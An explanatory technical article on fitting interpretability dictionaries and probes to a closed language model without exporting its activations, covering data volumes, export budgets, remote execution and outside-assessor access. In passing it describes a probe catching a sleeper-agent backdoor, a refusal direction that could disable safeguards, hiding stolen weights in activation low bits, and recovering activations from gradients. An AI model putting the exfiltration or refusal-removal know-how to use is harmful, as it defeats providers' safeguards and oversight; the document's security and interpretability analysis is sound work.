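# Training sparse dictionaries and probes on a closed model without exporting its activations

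## Dictionaries, probes and what the provider keeps secret

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and probes are small models that researchers train on the internal activations of a large language model to find out what it represents and how it computes. They are tools of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are both called dictionaries.

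Fitting any of these tools requires access to the model's internal numbers. Anyone can get these from an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the parameters (the weights). The developer of a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, keeps the weights on its own machines and sends outsiders little more than text. An outside researcher who wants a dictionary or a probe for a closed model therefore has to ask the provider, the organisation that owns and runs it. She could ask for the internal numbers, but a dictionary needs billions of samples. Or she could ask the provider to allow the fitting on its own systems and hand over only the finished tool.

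### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Given the sentence "The river bank flooded", the model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here each word is one token. The model then looks up a starting vector for each token, a list of d numbers, where d is the model's hidden width. The starting vector for "bank" is the same whether the sentence is about rivers or money.

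The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so it can carry something from "river" into the vector for "bank". The MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on each token's vector separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function such as setting negative numbers to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to d numbers. Neither part replaces the vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the layer as two additions (leaving out some rescaling steps):

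h′ = h + attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The residual stream is the running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. An activation is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer. For example, the token "bank" has one activation after the first layer and another after the second. The input and output of each MLP layer are also activations.

Suppose the hidden width d is 3 and "bank" enters a layer as the vector (0.4, 0.7, 2). Attention adds (3, 0, 0), using information from "river", which gives (3.4, 0.7, 2). The MLP layer then adds (0, 3, 0), which gives (3.4, 3.7, 2). Real vectors are much longer. The example model for all worked numbers has one trillion parameters, a hidden width of 7,168 and 16-bit activations, so one activation vector takes 14,336 bytes.

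Interpreting single entries of such a vector mostly fails, because one entry tends to respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than the vector has entries and gives each concept a direction that spans many entries. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis, but it motivates training a dictionary to search for those directions.

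### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds an activation from itself, under the rule that it may use only a few directions at a time. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set out the two common versions. The older one is

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

Here x is the activation and x̂ is its reconstruction. The encoder E is a matrix with n rows of d numbers, and the decoder D has n columns of d numbers, with n normally much larger than d. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and b and c are offsets that the SAE learns with the matrices. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the entries of z and so pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the strength of this penalty.

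The newer version drops the penalty and counts instead:

z = TopK(E(x − b))

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero, so the designer chooses the number of active entries directly. It also avoids the L1 penalty's side effect of shrinking every active entry towards zero. At the same sparsity, Gao and colleagues measured lower reconstruction error with TopK than with ReLU, and the gap grew with the size of the SAE.

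Each of the n entries is a latent. It has an encoder vector (its row of E) that detects it and a decoder vector (its column of D) that writes it. Here are four latents for the activation (3.4, 3.7, 2), with both offsets at zero:

| Latent | Encoder vector | Decoder vector | Score | Value with TopK, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
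| 3 | (1, −1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | −0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | (−1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0.3 | 0 |

The decoder adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) and 2 × (0, 0, 1) to get (3, 4, 2). The error is (0.4, −0.3, 0), and its squared length is 0.25. With ReLU, latent 4 would stay on at 0.3, the rebuilt vector would be (3, 4.3, 2), and the squared error would rise to 0.52. The loss would also include a penalty of 7.3λ. Training adjusts E, D and the offsets to lower the loss over a huge number of activations, without using any labels.

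A researcher may call latent 1 a feature if it turns out to fire on riversides and shorelines and on little else. Until someone has checked, "latent" is the safer word. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the exercise has to establish whether a dictionary's entries match the model's own features.

### The transcoder

A transcoder has the same parts and a different target. It takes the input of a model component, usually an MLP layer, and predicts that component's output:

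z = TopK(Ex + c)

ŷ = Dz + b

loss = ‖y − ŷ‖²

where x is what goes into the MLP layer and y is what comes out. In the toy case x = (3.4, 0.7, 2) and y = (0, 3, 0). Give one latent the encoder vector (1, 0, 0), an offset of −0.6 and the decoder vector (0, 1, 0). Its score is 3.4 − 0.6 = 2.8. If k = 1 and no other latent scores higher, the prediction is (0, 2.8, 0) and the squared error is 0.04. The latent is now a small claim about what the MLP layer does: when attention has brought in the "river" signal along the first entry, the layer writes along the second. An SAE fitted to y alone would find the (0, 1, 0) direction but not what triggered it.

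*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) compared transcoders and SAEs on MLP layers. On Pythia-160M, a small open model, transcoders scored 85.4% and SAEs 74.6% on an automated test of whether a written explanation of a latent predicts where it fires. However, swapping the plain transcoder into the model raised its prediction loss slightly more than swapping in the SAE (1.23% against 1.10%). Adding a direct linear path from input to output, a full d × d matrix, reduced the rise to 0.73% and left the explanations as good. The largest model in the comparison had about two billion parameters, so the ranking is untested near the size of the example model.

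### The linear probe

A probe starts from a property that the researcher has already chosen, and needs labelled examples of it. For a yes-or-no property the linear probe is

p = σ(w · x + b)

where w is a vector of d weights, b is a single number, and σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting consists of finding the w and b that make p high on the "yes" examples and low on the "no" examples.

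Suppose a probe for the property "this token refers to landscape" has w = (1, 1, −1) and b = −4. For "bank" in the river sentence, w · x = 3.4 + 3.7 − 2 = 5.1, so p = σ(1.1), or about 0.75. In "The savings bank failed", the activation might be (0.4, 1.7, 2), which gives w · x = 0.1 and p of about 0.02. A method that needs less compute skips the optimisation and sets w to the average activation on "yes" examples minus the average on "no" examples. With either method, a good probe shows that the information is present in the activation, but testing whether the model uses it requires intervening on the activation.

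### What the tools are for, and why open models do not suffice

Researchers use dictionaries when they do not know in advance what to look for, and probes when they do. Dictionaries help them compare a model before and after fine-tuning, because latents that fire more strongly afterwards point to what the extra training added. In some cases, researchers have traced misaligned behaviour to particular latents this way. Transcoders help to trace the steps behind an answer. Probes can monitor a model using little compute. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues probed a "sleeper agent", a model with a planted harmful behaviour that a trigger switches on. They built the probe from a few contrasting prompts in which the model answers yes or no to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. None of the prompts contained the trigger, but the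 probe still distinguished triggered inputs from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a triggered input outscored an ordinary one in more than 99% of random pairings. The planted behaviour may have been easy to detect, since the two groups of activations lay far apart.

Providers can already do all this on their own models. In 2024 OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Its reconstructions were far from complete. When they replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

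Outsiders have no such option. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no closed model whose provider makes its internal states available, and they conclude that closed models in their current form cannot support mechanistic interpretability. They recommend working on an open-weight model wherever possible. That is good advice for developing a method, but it does not help someone whose question is about the closed model itself, such as whether a system used by hundreds of millions of people has a backdoor.

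Whether a researcher can study an open model and apply the findings to a closed one depends on how alike separately trained models are inside. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form of this "universality", in which models arrive at similar algorithms but encode them differently, from a strong form, in which the internal representations themselves converge. Reusing a direction from one model in another would require the strong form. The evidence for the weak form is decent, but the evidence for the strong form rests mostly on similarity measures that recent work has found fragile. Dictionaries add another difficulty, since according to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) the same sparse autoencoder, trained twice on the same model and data, may yield different concepts. Even strong universality would not settle the backdoor question, because there is no reason to expect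 a quirk introduced by one company's fine-tuning to appear in another company's model.

### What the provider protects

The provider's first concern is to keep the weights secret, because anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. Activations can help someone recover the weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier work in which access to internals or outputs made it possible to recover parameters or embedding layers (the tables of starting vectors).

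Providers also keep the architecture secret, including the hidden width, the number and kind of layers, and other design choices that would help a competitor. In October 2026, Anthropic gave employee-level access to six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and gave up the right to block their publications. It may still ask them to remove a few narrow kinds of information, including architecture details and customer data, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Providers guard their training data too, since they may have licensed the text, gathered it from users or selected it by methods they consider trade secrets.

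The last thing the provider keeps secret is how to switch off the model's safeguards. Researchers have found a single direction in the residual stream of open models that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request. In the example model, such a direction is 7,168 numbers. It is of little direct use to someone who can only type prompts, but for someone who has the weights it may be most of what they need to switch off refusals. Dictionaries and probes are tools for finding directions like this one.

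### The boundary and the export budget

The boundary encloses the systems that the provider controls, including the weights, the activations and the training text, and data crosses it only with the provider's permission. A METR researcher using an Anthropic-issued laptop works inside the boundary wherever she sits, and the assessment she publishes crosses it. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let in four outside assessors, including the interpretability company Goodfire, though Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes the terms of Goodfire's access as vague. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors see some material only on site and receive an analysis of any information too sensitive to share. Fitting a dictionary inside the boundary and exporting only the dictionary applies the same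 idea to activations.

The export budget is the amount of data that the provider allows across the boundary for a project. It covers the whole project because many small files can hold as much data as one large one. A budget of one gigabyte has room for about 70,000 activations of the example model, far too few to fit a dictionary. The same budget has room for a finished SAE with 16,384 latents, which takes 0.47 gigabytes at 16 bits per number, or for a probe, which takes 14 kilobytes.

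But the budget limits only how much data can leave, and a 14-kilobyte probe could be the refusal direction. The provider therefore also needs a release review, a content check that every output must pass before it leaves.

The researcher's request then raises two questions. Can the tool be fitted inside the boundary well enough for her to trust it without seeing its training data? And is the finished tool safe to let out, given that it was trained on activations the provider will not release?

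## How much activation data the training needs

One multiplication gives the volume of activations that a dictionary needs:

bytes = tokens × hidden width × bytes per number × layers

For the example model, 3 billion tokens at one layer come to 3,000,000,000 × 7,168 × 2 × 1 bytes, or about 43 terabytes (TB). The text itself, at roughly four bytes per token, would take about 12 gigabytes (GB). The last factor in the calculation, "layers", is the number of vectors that the training reads for each token. An SAE on the residual stream reads one. A transcoder reads two, the input and the output of its MLP layer, so it needs 86 TB. If the example model had 60 layers, training an SAE at every layer would need 2.6 petabytes (PB), or 2,600 TB.

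### A run on a trillion-parameter model

The example model takes its parameter count and width from Kimi K2, an open-weight model by Moonshot AI whose public configuration file lists a hidden width of 7,168. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, the version that reasons at length before it answers. The run covered 3 billion tokens, about half the length of English Wikipedia, at one layer. The compressed activations took up about 33 TB, a little under a quarter less than the formula gives for raw 16-bit numbers.

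Goodfire added code for copying out activations to SGLang, an open-source program that runs large models at high speed. The team fed the model only existing text, because a model reads many tokens at a time but writes one at a time. Kimi K2 Thinking ran across eight GPUs, each holding a slice of the weights. The code copied the residual stream just after the MLP layer had added its output, when the GPUs had already merged their partial results, so it didn't have to stitch slices together. Each copy went to a spare area of GPU memory, then to main memory, then to disk, so the model never had to wait for a slower device. SGLang mixes tokens from unrelated documents to keep the GPUs busy, so a last step sorted the vectors back into documents and labelled each with its token.

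An eight-GPU node processed 14,000 tokens a second. At that rate, 3 billion tokens take 60 hours on one node or six hours on ten. Goodfire estimates that a more naive approach on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week. Ten nodes for one night is a modest request of a company that serves a trillion-parameter model to the public, so generating the activations is not what stops an outside researcher.

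### Why the count runs to billions

A latent learns from the tokens on which it is active. If an SAE has 131,072 latents and keeps 32 active per token, the average latent is active once in 4,096 tokens, so 3 billion tokens give it about 730,000 examples. With 16.8 million latents, the same data gives the average latent about 5,700 examples. Latents for rare concepts get far fewer.

Gao and colleagues measured how many tokens an SAE needs before its reconstruction error stops falling. The number grew roughly as n^0.65 on GPT-4 and n^0.6 on the much smaller GPT-2 small, where n is the number of latents. At the GPT-4 rate, going from 131,072 latents to 16.8 million takes about 23 times as many tokens. They point out that this scaling cannot continue forever, because if tokens grow more slowly than latents, each latent eventually gets almost no training signal. With k held constant, larger models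 in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error, and therefore more tokens.

In 2024, OpenAI trained a 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens, but lacked the compute to continue until the error levelled off. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published more than 400 SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models in *Gemma Scope* (2024). They used 4 billion tokens for dictionaries with 16,384 latents, 16 billion for those with about a million, and 8 billion for the widths in between. These token counts rise more slowly with width than they would under Gao and colleagues' rule, but the team chose them as budgets, and they are not evidence that the widest dictionaries had finished learning.

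Some researchers use far less. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with 50 million tokens each. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) trained its transcoders on 10 billion tokens, but the loss had mostly flattened after about 4,000 steps with a batch size of 4,096, which is about 16 million tokens if the batch size counts tokens. By contrast, *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) used 10 billion tokens for models as small as 135 million parameters. A flat loss curve probably shows that the common latents have settled, since they account for most of the error, but it is little evidence about the rare ones. So 3 billion tokens seems reasonable for a first dictionary on the example model, though the right number could be much higher or lower.

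| Tokens | Where researchers used this many | Volume at one layer of the example model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, on Gemma 2 2B | 0.72 TB |
| 3 billion | Goodfire, on Kimi K2 Thinking | 43 TB |
| 8 billion | Lieberum and colleagues, for most widths | 115 TB |
| 10 billion | *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters | 143 TB |
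| 40 billion | Gao and colleagues, on GPT-4 | 573 TB |

Whole suites of dictionaries need much more, because they cover many layers. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes (22 PB) of activations, at 32 bits per number. Its successor covers the Gemma 3 models, which have from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 PB of data for it. The example model has nearly 40 times as many parameters as the largest Gemma 3 model.

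### What a limit on outbound data allows

The example model's weights take 1 TB at 8 bits per parameter and 0.5 TB at 4 bits. One layer's activations for 3 billion tokens are 43 to 86 times as large as the weights. Even the 50-million-token run in the table would produce activations that take up more space than the 4-bit weights.

Providers have begun to use the size of the weights as a defence. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described "egress bandwidth controls", which restrict how fast data can flow out of the systems that hold the weights. A thief has to move hundreds of gigabytes, which is enough for security systems to notice and block the transfer before it finishes. Anthropic called the controls preliminary and gave no figure for the limit, but it expected to lower the limit enough to make stealing the weights undetected very difficult, even for an attacker who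 had got deep into its systems.

If a provider wants stealing the 4-bit weights to take at least 100 days, it has to limit unexplained outbound traffic to 5 GB a day. At that rate, exporting the 43 TB of activations would take more than 23 years.

The provider could make an exception for a researcher it trusts, but that would undo the protection. The 4-bit weights would make up only 1.2% of a 43 TB file, and an automated check would have trouble telling them from activations, since both are long lists of ordinary numbers. Anyone with access to the file before export could replace that share of it with weights. A more careful thief could overwrite only the last bit of each 16-bit number. Across the file's 21.5 trillion numbers, that would give 2.7 TB, enough to hold the 8-bit weights twice, and the activations would still look normal. The risk remains even if the researcher is trustworthy,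 since the thief could be an intruder or an employee on either side of the transfer.

A provider that protects its weights by limiting how much data leaves its servers therefore has to refuse bulk export of activations, but it could allow small samples. A limit of 5 GB a day would allow the export of about 350,000 activations, which is plenty for checking a probe on a few thousand examples, though the provider would still have to consider what those activations reveal.

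### The size of the finished tools

At 16 bits, a latent's two vectors take 28,672 bytes in the example model's dictionary, the same as two activations. The offsets add almost nothing. The size of an SAE is then

bytes = 2 × latents × hidden width × bytes per number

and a transcoder takes the same space. The direct linear path that Paulo and colleagues added to theirs would cost another 0.1 GB.

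| Export | Size at 16 bits | Time to leave at 5 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 14 KB | under a second |
| SAE, 16,384 latents | 0.47 GB | about 2 hours |
| SAE, 131,072 latents | 3.8 GB | 18 hours |
| SAE, 1,048,576 latents | 30 GB | 6 days |
| SAE, 16.8 million latents | 481 GB | 96 days |
| Activations, 3 billion tokens | 43 TB | over 23 years |

For most of the dictionary sizes in the table, exporting the trained SAE is much better than exporting the activations. With 131,072 latents, the SAE is about 11,000 times smaller than the activations used to train it. This advantage shrinks as the dictionary widens, and at 16.8 million latents the SAE is nearly as large as the model's 4-bit weights. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024) lists an even wider dictionary, with 34 million latents, that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. At the example model's width, a dictionary of that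 size would take 975 GB, about as much as the model itself at 8 bits. Exporting a file that large should trigger any alarm designed to detect stolen weights.

Dictionaries that span several layers can be larger still. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders, but only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. Each latent in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so the number of decoder vectors grows with the square of the number of layers. A cross-layer transcoder for the example model, with 60 layers and 131,072 latents per layer, would take up 3.6 TB, more than three times the size of the model's 8-bit weights. Sixty separate transcoders of the same width would take up 225 GB.

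### Making a dictionary fit the budget

The 131,072-latent SAE is almost four times the size of the one-gigabyte export budget from the previous section. Storing each number in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the file to 1.9 GB, which is still too large. Also halving the number of latents, to 65,536, brings it to 0.94 GB, which fits.

Whether 8 bits are enough depends on how much the rounding changes each vector. If each vector has its own scale, with the 256 levels spaced evenly between −4 and +4 times its typical entry size, the rounding error is about 1% of the vector's length and turns the vector by about half a degree. This is much smaller than the errors a sparse dictionary makes anyway. At 4 bits there are only 16 levels, so the error rises to about 15% and the vector turns by almost nine degrees, which could well matter. These estimates assume that a vector's entries follow a bell curve.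 A few unusually large entries would stretch the scale and make the rounding coarser for all the others.

Experience with 16 bits is encouraging. Lieberum and colleagues trained their SAEs at 32 bits, and *HalluSAE* (2026) ran the 131,072-latent versions at 16 bits to look for signs of hallucination in Gemma 2 9B. The provider can test 8 bits before export by running the 8-bit and higher-precision versions on the same activations and comparing their reconstruction errors.

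Deleting dead latents also makes a dictionary smaller without reducing its quality. Many wide dictionaries contain these latents, which have stopped firing altogether (the usual test is no activity in 10 million tokens). According to Gao and colleagues, only 12 million of the 34 million latents in Anthropic's dictionary were alive, so deleting the dead ones would cut the 975 GB file to about 340 GB. Gao and colleagues' own training method left only 7% of latents dead in the 16-million-latent SAE, so better dictionaries have less to delete.

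A dictionary that is narrow from the start will probably miss some features, most likely the rare ones. He et al. found that wider SAEs reconstruct activations better with the same number of active latents, and their analysis of the learned directions suggests that at least some of the extra latents are new features, not just combinations of old ones. Missing rare features may be acceptable to a researcher who wants an overview of what the model represents. It could defeat the purpose for one looking for a backdoor that a handful of inputs trigger, and she would do better to negotiate a larger budget or to use the wide dictionary inside the boundary and take out only the results.

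### Saving the activations or streaming them

The provider still has to move 43 TB of activations from the model to the training job inside the boundary. It can save them to disk first or stream them, feeding them to the training job as the model produces them and then discarding them.

Either way, the activations need shuffling, because neighbouring tokens in a document produce similar vectors and the dictionary learns less from a batch of similar vectors. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled their saved activations in groups of about a million. In He and colleagues' streaming set-up, the language model fills a buffer in memory and the SAE draws activations from it in random order. Once the SAE has used half the buffer, the model refills it and the system shuffles it all again. A buffer of a million activations would take 14 GB for the example model, which fits easily in one machine's memory.

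He et al. streamed activations during training because they lacked the storage to save them in advance. An activation of Llama 3.1 8B takes 8 KB, compared with 2 bytes for the token, and they estimated that saving the activations would need about 2 TB of disk with a read speed of 500 MB/s. With streaming, one GPU was enough to run the model and train the SAE. However, training another dictionary width at the same layer requires generating the same activations again.

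Google DeepMind's team had enough storage and preferred to save activations. They estimated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once, and they expected this to hold in general. Saving also let them retrain at any time and run several training jobs from one shared server. They said streaming makes more sense when disk space is short or when the team knows all its settings in advance.

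The cost advantage looks smaller for the example model. Suppose storage costs 80 cents per terabyte per day and a GPU costs 3 dollars an hour. Keeping 43 TB of activations then costs about 34 dollars a day. Generating them again at Goodfire's speed takes 480 GPU-hours, or about 1,440 dollars, which would pay for six weeks of storage. Saving the activations is therefore cheaper only if the researcher asks for a second run within about six weeks. These prices are rough, but a provider is unlikely to choose on cost alone when the sums are this small.

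Speed also favours saving activations over streaming them. Lieberum and colleagues could train a 131,072-latent SAE on about 91,000 activations a second using eight of Google's TPU chips. The example model's vectors are twice as wide as those of Gemma 2 9B, so training might run at half that speed, which is still three times as fast as one of Goodfire's nodes produced activations. With streaming, either several nodes have to feed each training job or the training hardware sits idle much of the time. If the researcher fixes her settings beforehand, though, six SAEs with different widths and sparsity can train side by side on one stream, and the model has to process the text only once.

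Streaming activations is more secure than saving them. A saved set is a 43 TB copy of the model's internal behaviour on disk, readable by every administrator, backup system and intruder with access to the storage. If the provider labels each vector with its source token, as Goodfire did, the files also link the activations to the exact text that produced them. With streaming, only the 14 GB in the buffer exist at any moment, and they are gone when the job ends. The provider can keep the list of texts instead, which takes about 12 GB, and regenerate the activations if anyone needs to repeat the run.

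A provider that saves the activations should keep them on the same protected systems as the weights and delete them once the researcher has accepted the dictionary. That limits exposure to a few weeks and still allows retraining. Streaming is better when the text includes customers' conversations, or when the researcher needs only one run.

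## Who runs the training and what crosses the boundary

The training job has to run next to the activations, whether the provider saves them or streams them. The provider's staff can run it from written instructions. The researcher can send code to a service that runs it beside the model, or she can come and work on the provider's machines. Both sides can also rent computers from a third company, with chips that stop the machine's operator from reading what runs on them. In every case the finished dictionary leaves and the activations stay, but the arrangements differ in who learns what and how much each side has to take on trust.

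| Arrangement | What goes in | What comes out | Who can see what | Who pays for compute | Whom each side must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider trains to a specification | Written instructions, perhaps some text | Dictionary and training log | Provider sees everything; researcher sees only the exports | Provider, unless it bills the researcher | Researcher trusts the provider to follow the instructions; provider needs almost no trust |
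| Remote execution | Code and text | Values that the code marks for saving | Provider sees the code and results; researcher sees the saved values | Whoever funds the service | Provider trusts its own checks on code and outputs; researcher trusts the service to run her code on the right model |
| Researcher on the provider's machines | A person and her methods | Findings, and any files that pass review | Researcher sees activations and much else; provider can watch her work | Usually the provider | Provider trusts the person; researcher trusts the provider not to shape her conclusions |
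| Hardware isolation at a third party | Encrypted weights and text, and code both sides have read | Outputs agreed in advance | Neither side sees the other's secret inputs; the operator sees neither | Both, by agreement | Both trust the chip maker and the operator's physical security |

### The provider trains to a specification

The researcher specifies the training run, for example an SAE on the residual stream about two thirds of the way through the model, with 65,536 latents, 32 of them active per token, trained on 3 billion tokens of a named public text collection. She also specifies the batch size, the learning rate, the random seed and the measurements to run on held-out text. She can instead supply the text herself, which comes to about 12 GB and doesn't count against the export budget because it is being sent in. She gets back a dictionary of just under 1 GB and a log of the training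 loss.

Generating the activations takes 480 GPU-hours, and training would take about 150 chip-hours more at half the speed Google DeepMind's team reported for Gemma 2. At 3 dollars an hour, the computing would cost under 2,000 dollars. A provider will probably spend more on the engineer who sets up the job and the people who review the result.

The engineer's availability also limits the quality of the dictionary. A first SAE often has too many dead latents or the wrong sparsity, and every correction has to wait until the engineer is free. The researcher can request several SAEs with different settings at once and choose one to export after reading the measurements, but this only covers the choices she foresaw.

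This arrangement suits the provider because no outside code runs near the weights. The researcher, however, cannot tell whether the provider used the wrong version of the model, dropped some of the text or removed latents it found embarrassing. She also could not tell an honest mistake from a deliberate change. The specification may also reveal her question. If she asks for a dictionary trained on conversations about one particular government, the provider learns what she suspects before she has any results.

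### Sending the experiment to the model

A remote execution service lets researchers run and rerun their own code without going through an engineer. The best-documented one for studying language model internals is the publicly funded National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which keeps large models loaded on its GPUs. Researchers use it through NNsight, an open-source library that extends PyTorch. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) explains how the two work together.

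The researcher writes ordinary PyTorch code inside a marked block. NNsight records the operations, and the values that pass between them, as a graph to run later. Edges called getters carry values from the model's computation into the researcher's, and edges called setters carry results back into the model. In one example, the researcher sets three neurons in an MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B to 10, and the model writes "lie" instead of "truth". The combined graph cannot contain a loop, so an experiment cannot feed a value from a later layer into an earlier one in the same pass.

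NNsight then writes the graph to a text file and sends it to NDIF. Each GPU group that holds a slice of the model receives the whole graph and runs it alongside that slice. The first group collects the results and puts them in a store. The researcher's computer downloads the values her code marked with `.save()` from there, and everything else stays on the server.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues list training loops among the things a graph can express, so the researcher could fit an SAE this way:

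1. A getter reads the residual stream at the chosen layer for one batch of text.
2. Her operations compute the latents, the reconstruction and the loss.
3. They compute the gradient and adjust the encoder, the decoder and the offset.
4. The loop repeats until the text runs out.
5. Only the finished encoder, decoder and offset carry the `.save()` mark.

There are no setters, because fitting an SAE reads from the model without changing it.

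Running the experiment beside the model, as NDIF does, saves a lot of network traffic. Petals, an older system, spreads a model over many volunteers' computers. When a user wants to change activations, Petals sends them to her and she sends them back. On a network that carried about 60 MB a second, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found the two systems about equally fast at ordinary text processing, but NDIF was much faster when the experiment altered activations. One batch of 4,096 activations from the example model takes 59 MB, so it would occupy that network for about a second in each direction. The team also compared NDIF with a researcher's own cluster, on models of up to 66 billion parameters. NDIF was faster from about 3 billion parameters upwards, mainly because the user did not have to load the model first. These tests used a single batch of 32 short examples, so they provide little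 evidence about a dictionary run that would occupy a shared model for days.

NDIF serves open-weight models, and its designers, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, call its lack of access to models like GPT-4 and Claude a key limitation. They consider it technically feasible for the companies to offer the same kind of service and encourage them to do so. NDIF had no reason to limit what its users save, since anyone authorised to use one of its models can get the weights elsewhere. A closed provider would therefore have to change several things.

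Most urgently, a closed provider would have to block all reads of the model's parameters. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues list access to parameters among NNsight's features, and NDIF gives each user a copy of them so that one person's experiment cannot damage the model for everyone else. This protects well against accidents but not against theft, because a user could steal the weights by reading the copy.

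The provider of a closed model would also have to hide its architecture. NNsight users first download a "meta" version of the model, which has the names and shapes of all the parts but no weights. For a closed model, those names and shapes are also secret. The provider could instead hand out a stand-in with a single readable point, labelled something like "residual stream, late layer", and let the researcher write her code against that.

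Finally, the service would need to treat every save as an export. The researcher would declare the outputs and their sizes before the run, and the service would refuse anything else and subtract each file from the export budget. Reruns would count too, so four rounds of tuning with a 0.94 GB dictionary would use almost 4 GB if she downloaded each version. She could avoid this by saving only a few summary numbers until she had chosen the settings.

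NNsight wraps 217 basic PyTorch operations, so the provider's reviewer reads a graph of familiar steps instead of an arbitrary program. Anthropic's older in-house system, Garçon, let its researchers run any code inside the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that this made sharing one copy of the model unsafe, so every user needed a separate one. For the example model, that means at least 500 GB of GPU memory per person. Even with NNsight, someone can use ordinary operations to hide other data in a dictionary's numbers, so reading the code does not replace the release review.

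### Why the researcher cannot keep the optimiser

In one variant, the researcher does most of the training on her own computers, where she holds the encoder and decoder. The provider runs the model on a batch of text, computes the gradient (how the loss would change if each number in the dictionary rose slightly) and sends it to her. Her optimiser, the program that turns gradients into adjustments, updates the dictionary, and she sends the new version back for the next batch. This is appealing because the activations seem to stay with the provider. Companies already train models across many phones in roughly this way, so that people's data stays on their own devices.

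The gradient has one value for each dictionary parameter. For 131,072 latents that is 3.8 GB per step, or about 376 TB over 100,000 steps, which would take 206 years to send at the 5 GB a day from the previous section. The activations for the whole run are only 43 TB. A gradient is larger than the activations it is computed from whenever the batch has fewer tokens than twice the number of latents, here 262,144. With batches that large, 3 billion tokens would give only about 11,400 updates.

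Compression does not rescue the idea, because of what the gradient consists of. For a transcoder, with the sum running over all tokens in the batch, it is

decoder gradient = 2 Σ (ŷ − y) zᵀ

which is the reconstruction errors multiplied by the latent values. If the batch has 30,000 tokens, the provider could send the two factors separately, in about 0.43 GB instead of 3.8 GB. But the researcher holds the decoder, so she can compute ŷ from the latent values and subtract the error, which gives her y, the activation itself. The compact form of the gradient is therefore the activations in a light disguise.

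The full gradient also reveals activations, mostly through the encoder. In the toy transcoder from the first section, x = (3.4, 0.7, 2), the true output is (0, 3, 0) and the prediction is (0, 2.8, 0). The gradient for the latent's offset is 2 × (2.8 − 3) = −0.4. The gradient for its encoder vector is the same number times the input, or (−1.36, −0.28, −0.8). Dividing the encoder gradient by the offset gradient gives the exact input activation, (3.4, 0.7, 2).

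With a larger batch, each latent's gradient is a sum over all the tokens that activated it, which mixes their contributions unless only one token activated it. In a batch of 30,000 tokens, a latent that fires on average once in 30,000 tokens has a 37% chance of firing exactly once, and when it does, the researcher can recover that token's activation in full. A wide dictionary has many such rare latents, and they tend to fire on the unusual text that a provider would most like to keep private.

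The provider could add random noise to the gradients, but enough noise to hide a single activation would probably also hide the signal for rare latents. Running the optimiser inside the boundary is simpler. The common optimisers are a few lines of public code, so the researcher loses nothing by sending hers with the training loop.

### Working on the provider's machines

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they would let outside assessors work inside their systems. This arrangement gives a researcher the most freedom, since she can look at activations, notice something odd and change her method the same afternoon. It also requires the most trust in her personally, because she will remember what she sees.

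Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) explains why the company chose this route. Some information about its safety work could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so Anthropic cannot publish it. The company gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, the six METR researchers have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They do not have access to the model's architecture.

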